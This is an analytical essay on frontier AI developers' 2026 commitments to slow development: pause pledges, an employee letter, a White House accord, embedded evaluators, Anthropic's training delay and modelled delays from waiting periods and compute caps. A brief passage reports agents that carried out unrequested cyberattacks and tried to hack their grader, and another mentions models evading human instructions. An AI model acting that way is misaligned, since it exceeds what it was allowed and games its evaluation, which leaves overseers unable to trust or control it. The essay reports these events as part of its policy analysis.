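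Developers also began to weaken their more demanding commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

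Anthropic did keep a narrower promise to delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a discussion of fictional scenarios on the forum LessWrong, quotes an appendix to the new policy that requires Anthropic, if it is ahead of its rivals, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead. Unlike the old promise, this one lapses when rivals catch up, and Anthropic decides whether it is ahead.

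The difference mattered within the year. In November, Anthropic said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If the old rule had still covered that threshold, the company would have had to stop training or be certain that its models were safe. The new policy gave it far more freedom in how to respond.

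Anthropic had made a substantial sacrifice before it made any of these promises. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That is about four times as long as the delay it announced in November 2026, although postponing a first product is different from postponing the training of a new model in the middle of a race. Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices has therefore not risen steadily as it made more promises.

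### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

Anthropic was already arguing for stronger rules by June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A Fudan University summary of an Anthropic report describes a proposal for leading laboratories to jointly slow or pause training under strict conditions. These statements were about what governments and the whole industry should do, and Anthropic gave up little by making them.

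The next event was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In his September essay, Amodei describes how a swarm of AI agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that evaluated their performance. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) connected this incident with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI, on the grounds that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone.

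*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces a list of 1,134 signatories copied on the day of publication. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A few days later the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories. The early list included 267 people who signed anonymously, some of whom probably expected that signing openly could harm them.

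The letter required almost no sacrifice from their employers, and it is not good evidence that employees forced reluctant executives to change course. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic's statement of support, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, cited the company's own June research.

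One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, asked for more from the companies, writing that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September. He proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic promised only to accept the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination among companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

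Amodei's rivals responded quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that AI companies needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

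Anthropic's offer would require a real though modest sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent, so the company would lose some control over what outsiders learn about it. The three rival executives replied only with statements, and none promised to delay training a model or to give outsiders access.

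But Altman had just told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a sale can be expensive, but it doesn't limit what a company builds. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, they would show that they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the regulated companies, or were playing election politics.

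### An accord without dates

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

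None of these terms limits the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". At the same event, Trump supported building data centres quickly and promised that the companies would benefit the communities around them (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

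The government then set up a task force to oversee the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its creation on 4 October, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported on 15 October that it had adopted a charter. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

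By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

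The companies also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, which is weaker than a promise. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. These promises require little of the companies, especially Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already let outside evaluators in.

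### Evaluators, a delay and a waiting period

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in six METR staff as embedded evaluators. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

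Giving evaluators access is an action, and it exposes a company to embarrassment. For example, METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up strengthened the case for slowing the company down. But access by itself doesn't slow a company, which can carry on even if an evaluator reports that it is moving dangerously fast.

Anthropic accepted larger costs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment (how reliably they do what people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company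 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some products. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Constantin notes that they included several of its most senior capabilities staff, presumably the people a company in a race would least want to move off that work.

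These actions make Anthropic the clearest case of a frontier developer accepting a costly constraint. However, Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller research projects would continue and recover some of the lost time. Outsiders also have to trust his account of the original November schedule unless the evaluators confirm it. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after its initial public offering raised $81 billion.

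The 14-day waiting period is a promise about how Anthropic will use, in its own research, future models that advance the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. Amodei called it an experiment, so Anthropic could lengthen or end the wait without breaking its promise.

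Amodei wants Congress to make the whole industry wait at least four times as long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the company's offer was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Amodei's reluctance to do more alone fits the company's argument since February that rivals would overtake a developer that slowed down by itself.

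### The intervals in 2026

| Date | Event | Days since the July letter | Kind | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Letter from AI company staff | 0 | Statement | Almost none |
| 12 September | Anthropic offers access to embedded evaluators | 46 | Promise | Less control over what outsiders learn |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | 46 | Statements | Almost none |
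| 29 September | White House accord | 63 | Promise without dates | Staff and auditors' fees |
| 15 October | METR staff have access at Anthropic | 79 | Action | Outside scrutiny |
| Mid-November | OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators | About 110 | Action | Outside scrutiny |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones training | 125 | Action | Part of its position in the race |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | 125 | Promise | Later use of new models in research |
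| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | 128 | Promise | Staff and auditors' fees |

Anthropic promised access and announced 33 days later that METR had it. The company announced the training delay after it had begun, so there was no wait between promise and compliance. This supports the expectation that AI companies can comply much faster than egg producers, at least when they set their own terms.

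Anthropic announced its delay 125 days after the letter, which is close to the 110 days soy traders took to agree to their moratorium. But the soy traders who signed controlled most of the market, whereas Anthropic acted alone and for six weeks. The other leading AI companies did much less in those four months. They endorsed a slower pace, but the accord they signed doesn't require it.

Campaigners have been asking for a pause since March 2023, about 44 months before Anthropic's six-week delay, which is a small part of what they wanted. If the delay counts as a concession to them, their campaign, measured from that first demand, has been slower than the Bangladesh factory campaign, in which unions won most of their terms after about three years.

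### What pushed the companies

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI progress had sped up since the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could attempt. He thought a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

The timing supports what he says about the incident. The letter, the essay, the accord and the first embedded evaluators all followed within months, after three years in which developers had mostly made promises on paper. This is a more hopeful precedent than Bangladesh, where the factory fires before Rana Plaza led almost no brands to act. But Anthropic had begun to argue for coordinated slowing in June, before the July letter. An executive also has an incentive to say that he responded to evidence rather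 than to pressure.

Employees may have mattered more as sought-after recruits than as signatories. In the November essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, though nobody outside the companies can check this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects candidates may name a practice partly to show they will fit in, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters. If Amodei is right, this could help explain why OpenAI gave evaluators access two months after Anthropic promised to.

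Resignations also added public pressure. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, shortly before Amodei's essay, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Politicians noticed, and their attention may have mattered more to the companies than losing one researcher. Amodei did not list the resignation among his two reasons for changing his mind, but few executives would have, even if it had influenced them.

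Berkowitz put more weight on politics. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections. Data centres were unpopular, talk of doom had frightened people, and members of Congress were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that they could act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen.

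This explanation fits the White House accord well. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation most when a whole industry took part, and six of the largest companies signed the accord together. The explanation fits Anthropic's later behaviour less well. In November Amodei asked for a federal law that would let the government block dangerous models, let states go further and leave companies liable for the harm they caused. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation probably wouldn't ask for all of that, although a company in the lead might welcome rules that also slowed its rivals.

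Anthropic's competitive position may explain why it gave up one promise to pause and then slowed down nine months later. In February an executive objected to unilateral commitments because competitors might be far ahead. By the autumn Karpf described Anthropic as winning. Amodei concedes in the November essay that setting an example works better for the leading company. A delay is also less dangerous for a company with a lead, and the promise Anthropic retained in February applies only while it has a lead. If this was the main cause, campaigners should not expect a trailing developer to slow down too.

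The evidence that outside campaigns changed the companies' behaviour is thin. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that watchdogs had for years urged the industry to slow down, but that pressure had mounted in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Axios wrote in July that the co-founders and chief scientists of leading laboratories were increasingly championing what had once been a campaign by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. This shows that the two sides had come to agree on something, but not that the campaigners persuaded the executives.

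Google DeepMind offers the most suggestive sequence of events. After Michael Trazzi's hunger strike in 2025, Hassabis was reportedly open to a conditional pause, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's essay. But he responded to the essay within nine hours, so it was plainly the immediate cause. Google DeepMind has not obviously changed course either. Constantin noted that on 29 November it credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving AI.

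Comparing the four laboratories that endorsed a slower pace on 12 September can't show whether protests had an effect, because protesters had made demands of all of them. Irreplaceable's walkout for a freeze came on 20 October, too late to influence the essay or the accord. There is somewhat better evidence that local campaigns against data centres had an influence. Berkowitz lists the unpopularity of data centres first among the conditions behind the September statements, and on the day of the accord Trump felt the need to promise benefits to communities near data centres.

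Better evidence would be testimony from executives about why they acted, or internal messages showing that a protest or petition changed a decision. Until such evidence appears, campaigners can reasonably say that they helped make slowing down a familiar idea, but not that they caused the delay.

### Whether the cheap steps came first for a reason

Supporters of gradual escalation could argue that the earlier promises made the fast moves of 2026 possible. The companies with the most developed policies tended to go furthest. Anthropic, which published the first detailed scaling policy, postponed training. OpenAI, which published its own framework three months later, accepted embedded evaluators. SpaceX's AI business had only a draft framework by early 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 Musk offered only a three-word statement of agreement and a signature on the accord.

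This pattern may reflect existing differences between the companies more than the effect of their promises. Anthropic held back its first model before it had any scaling policy, so it may already have been more willing than others to write policies and accept delays. McDonnell and colleagues tried to address the same problem by matching similar companies, which is hardly possible with so few frontier developers.

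Anthropic's speed is better evidence that the cheap commitments helped. METR already had people who knew how to evaluate frontier models, partly because developers had spent three years writing policies that called for such evaluations. Six of them could start work within about a month of Amodei's promise. A company that had to find and train its first evaluators in September 2026 would have needed much longer. The earlier commitments seem to have left something ready to use, as the labour groups' draft contract did in Bangladesh.

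The promises to stop fared much worse. Of the commitments that demanded little at first, Anthropic's original pledge to pause was the most likely to become a serious constraint, but the company withdrew it months before it slowed down. The fastest progress came after that withdrawal, which should have set the whole process back if every promise made the next one easier.

The other reading is that a crisis let the industry skip steps. This explains the timing better, because more happened in the four months after the July letter than in the three years before it. But even during the crisis, the industry moved roughly from easier commitments to harder ones: a letter, a promise of access, the access itself and then a delay. The crisis seems to have sped up the steps instead of removing them. Amodei wrote that his three steps did not have to come strictly in order, but he still put evaluators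 first.

Both readings overstate how far the companies have moved. One developer has postponed one training run by six weeks, on terms it wrote and can change. Nobody has yet tested whether a campaign could win a longer delay, or a delay from an unwilling company.

The first months of 2027 will provide some evidence. The six signatories of the accord should have hired their auditors by 31 December 2026, and they have to set their internal standards by the end of January. Anthropic has to decide whether its models are secure and aligned enough to begin training. If fear after the summer's incident was the main cause, companies may let deadlines slip and shorten their delays as the memory fades. Companies should keep these promises even without pressure from a recent incident if the new evaluators and auditors make it harder to back out.

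## What a constraint costs a developer and how much time it buys

Anthropic chose to delay its own training. To win a longer delay, or one from an unwilling company, campaigners would have to raise the cost of refusing. Johnston, the former Humane League campaigner, said in 2023 that a company gives in when it expects withstanding the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand.

The rule resembles Baron and Diermeier's model, but Johnston drew it from experience with food companies and called it speculation, not a statistical finding. The costs of resisting and of conceding can both be hard to estimate. A company that resists may lose sales, upset its staff and business partners, or invite regulation. A company that concedes may gain something, since cage-free eggs are good for marketing. Executives also sometimes do what they think is right. Amodei says that Anthropic has often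 given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Johnston allowed for such cases but thought the rule explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and those that didn't.

### Bounded and open-ended costs

A food company that goes cage-free pays a low double-digit percentage more for one ingredient. A moderately large campaign can easily threaten the company with a bigger loss.

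Johnston doubted that this would work on AI developers. If AI is as valuable as they believe, a company that falls even slightly behind might lose far more than any campaign could take from it, and the loss might have no clear limit. Johnston's example was Google, which had more than 90% of the web search market and still treated the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing as an emergency. Johnston suggested that years of bad publicity haven't slowed the oil industry much because selling more oil is worth much more than a good reputation.

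Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). If a constraint reduced that by 1%, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion, nearly three times the estimated $6 billion that the whole US egg industry would have to invest to give up cages.

But the harm to a developer can be limited even when its size is very uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months this year to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. OpenAI is still a frontier developer. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, so investors evidently didn't think losing a few weeks would ruin the company.

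The cost also depends on whether rivals accept the same constraint. In the September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. If one company is three weeks ahead of another and both agree to wait 60 days before using each new model in their research, both will progress more slowly, but the leader will probably still be about three weeks ahead. If it waited alone, it could lose its lead. Under a joint constraint, each company's cost is therefore closer to what eggs cost a restaurant, a sum it can at least try to estimate. Campaigners would have to win over several companies instead of one, but each would have less reason to refuse.

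Campaigners could also try to make resistance more expensive. Someone replying to Johnston suggested that Microsoft might be more vulnerable than OpenAI, because campaigners could call for a boycott of everything Microsoft sells. The same would apply to Google, but a boycott of other products would not help much against a company that sells little besides AI.

### Whether waiting makes a constraint dearer or cheaper

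A developer has more to lose as it grows. Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect a profit. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that this would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Altman seems to share their concern about public markets, since he has said that OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company.

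Faster progress also means that a developer gives up more by accepting a constraint. Amodei told CNBC, as Huamani reports, that AI's help with research was like moving from a car that does 60 miles an hour to one that can do 200, and that Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90. On those figures, the company is giving up more than half its possible speed. A limit of 90 would not have slowed it when its top speed was 60. Campaigners who want a speed limit would therefore have found it easiest to ask for one before developers could reach it, as Karnofsky proposed with conditional commitments. But a company that agreed to a limit before it had any effect would have a strong reason to abandon it later, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

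Other changes make it easier for companies to concede. Public alarm makes refusing riskier, because voters frightened of AI may support harsher laws. Berkowitz suggested after the September statements that the companies might be choosing between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches", which is a much easier choice than one between leading and failing. Leicht expects the government to slow the companies soon anyway. If they expect this too, they lose less by agreeing to slow down first, and they may get to shape the terms.

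So a company that slows down alone probably loses more than it used to, while companies that slow down together may lose less. This would explain why Anthropic's rivals endorsed a slower pace within hours in September but have not postponed their own training. It also means that campaigners who wait are relying on companies to cooperate. Leicht describes the consensus in Washington and San Francisco as fragile and changing by the week. If it collapses, campaigners will face richer companies that once again have to act alone.

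### Whether China would catch up

An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the administration to discuss pacing with China anyway. David Sacks made the same objection to Amodei's proposal, and Amodei largely accepts it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down. In his September essay, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them.

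The size of the lead determines how much this rules out. The United States is only a few months ahead of China in research, by Parrack's account, but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. An American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. It could match China's pace while using part of its computing power for research and the rest for safety, security and customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one and equates it with a lead of one to two years.

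The computing advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies couldn't, or if export controls on chips failed, and Parrack considers both cases. Anthropic argued in a May policy paper that the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese developers from evading those controls and from training their models on the output of American ones. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as beyond question.

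If the United States slowed down, China would also slow to some extent. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A spy who copies a finished model can eliminate a lead of any length overnight. Parrack thinks developers aren't on course to protect their models against a foreign state, and that pacing would give them time to do so. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, given that no other country can currently produce a frontier model.

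These replies work better for short delays than for long ones. A delay of a month or two fits within even a small research lead. A year's delay would use up that lead several times over, unless China slowed too or America's extra computing power made up the difference. The many years of slowdown Lifland thinks necessary would exceed every estimate of the American lead. The China objection is therefore a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against the waiting periods Amodei has proposed.

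### How a win can move the deadline

An AI developer that slows down may give campaigners more time to win their next demand, which a restaurant chain doesn't do by switching to cage-free eggs. If campaigners have to finish before AI reaches some milestone, a constraint that postpones the milestone also postpones their deadline.

Lifland has estimated the size of this effect for the measures in Amodei's November essay, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve AI, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges.

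Lifland made generous assumptions about how strictly companies would apply the wait. In the calculation for 60 to 90 days, the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and Congress is very unlikely to pass a law by January. For the 14-day estimate, Lifland assumed that companies would keep the rule throughout the period when AI research speeds up, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

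*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's latest model but measures the delay to superintelligence. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than most of Lifland's, partly because superintelligence comes later, so companies wait more times before reaching it. The two sets of results are consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because an error in the shared model would affect both.

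A wait delays a company so little because its research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach the dangerous stage. If all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

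The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run gains almost no time, though it looked like the biggest concession any developer had made. Lifland's modelling suggests that a delay of this length, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

### Why a limit on computing power buys more

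Limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable might cause a much larger delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift some computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

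In their example, an unconstrained developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows roughly what a cut from 64% to 15% would do. He takes the rate of software progress to be proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. If labour stayed the same, the cut would reduce the rate of progress to about 52% of what it had been. The real slowdown would be greater, because AI researchers run on computing power too and the cap covers what they use.

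The cap would also become looser as companies bought more chips, unless somebody tightened it. If a company's total computing power grew by 180% a year, a rate used in some of these models, then after about 17 months 15% of its total would equal 64% of what it has today.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason to prefer limits on computing power. Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power, and Tadepalli argues that this reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half. If that is right, a waiting period does not address a major cause of the acceleration.

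A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when newer models would make a bigger difference to the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and Dean, rates the cap as about as good as the waiting period or slightly better, and favors combining the two if politically feasible.

Either measure needs verification. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all such restrictions require an audit of computing power, because a company could obey a waiting period on the computers that inspectors watch and break it on others. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method wouldn't be robust enough against companies under pressure to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra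 safeguards.

All these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user ronbodkin, changes one major assumption in a model based on the AI Futures Project's. It assumes that AI gets better much more slowly at judging which results will matter in real use, because that is hard to measure during training. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is longer than the delay from any constraint discussed here. The ranking of the constraints is probably more reliable than the estimated delay in days for each.

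Some demands cost a developer money without delaying its progress on capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, it loses business but reaches each new capability on the same date. In the main version of the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Campaigners could reasonably want such a measure because it reduces risk, but it would not give them more time to win their next demand.

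A delay at one company may not gain time either. If Anthropic postpones a dangerous capability by four weeks while a rival is two weeks behind, the rival gets there first and the world gains only two weeks. The time gained can't exceed the company's lead, just as a slowdown in America can't gain more time than its lead over China if China doesn't slow too. A developer that slows down alone therefore tends to lose the most and give campaigners the least extra time. By contrast, a grocer that gives up caged eggs helps hens whatever its competitors do.

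### Whether one win pays for the next

Campaigners can test a demand by comparing the delay it would cause with the time they need to win the next demand. If the delay is at least as long, it makes up for the time spent winning the next demand. If it is shorter, each round uses up some of the time they have left.

Amodei promised access for evaluators in one essay and announced constraints on speed in a second about eleven weeks later. That gap is one possible length for a round.

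| Constraint | Milestone it delays | Estimated delay | At least eleven weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | No |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | No |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | No |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | No |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | No |
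| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Yes |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Yes |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid AI self-improvement | About a year | Yes |

No constraint Anthropic has adopted passes the test. The longer waiting period passes only for campaigners who think they can still influence events after AI has taken over AI research. The cap passes easily and would allow time for four eleven-week rounds.

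However, eleven weeks is a poor guide to how long a campaign takes. It is the gap between two announcements by one company, Anthropic, which wrote its own terms during a period of unusual alarm. Nobody has shown that campaigners caused either announcement. The gap also excludes anything that happened inside Anthropic before September, and the company may have been planning both steps together. Getting a reluctant developer to accept the same constraint, or Congress to impose it, would almost certainly take longer.

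The longer the next campaign round takes, the fewer demands would delay superintelligence long enough to cover it. The soy traders agreed to their moratorium in 110 days, and a 60-day wait would still delay superintelligence by slightly more than that. If the next round takes two years, even the cap would delay superintelligence by only one year.

A demand that fails the test can still help. Let *R* be the time left before the milestone, *T* the length of each round and *D* the delay that each win buys. If campaigners can finish the first round in time and *D* is less than *T*, the number of rounds they can complete is the whole-number part of

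(*R* − *D*) / (*T* − *D*).

With a year left and rounds of eleven weeks, campaigners could complete four rounds if their wins caused no delay. They could complete five if each win added two weeks, and 21 if each added nine, because nine weeks replaces most of the time spent on a round. A group that needs two years to win its first demand gains no time in this example, because the year ends before its first win.

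The formula overstates how much time gradual campaigns gain, because it assumes that every win adds a new delay. In practice, a stricter rule often replaces a weaker one. If companies already wait 14 days, lengthening the wait to 60 or 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about six more weeks, not another two months. Delays that start later may also gain less time, because companies will already have used their newest models to speed up some of the research.

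Campaigners could avoid some of these extra rounds by asking for a constraint that tightens without a new campaign. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the LessWrong user annawang suggests a legal waiting period that starts at ten days and might rise to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. Amodei's proposed law would similarly let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

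Under Johnston's rule, though, a developer would compare the cost of resisting with the cost of the whole schedule, including the 90 days at the end. If it thought the increases might never happen, it would have less reason to object, but campaigners would then have to fight for each increase.
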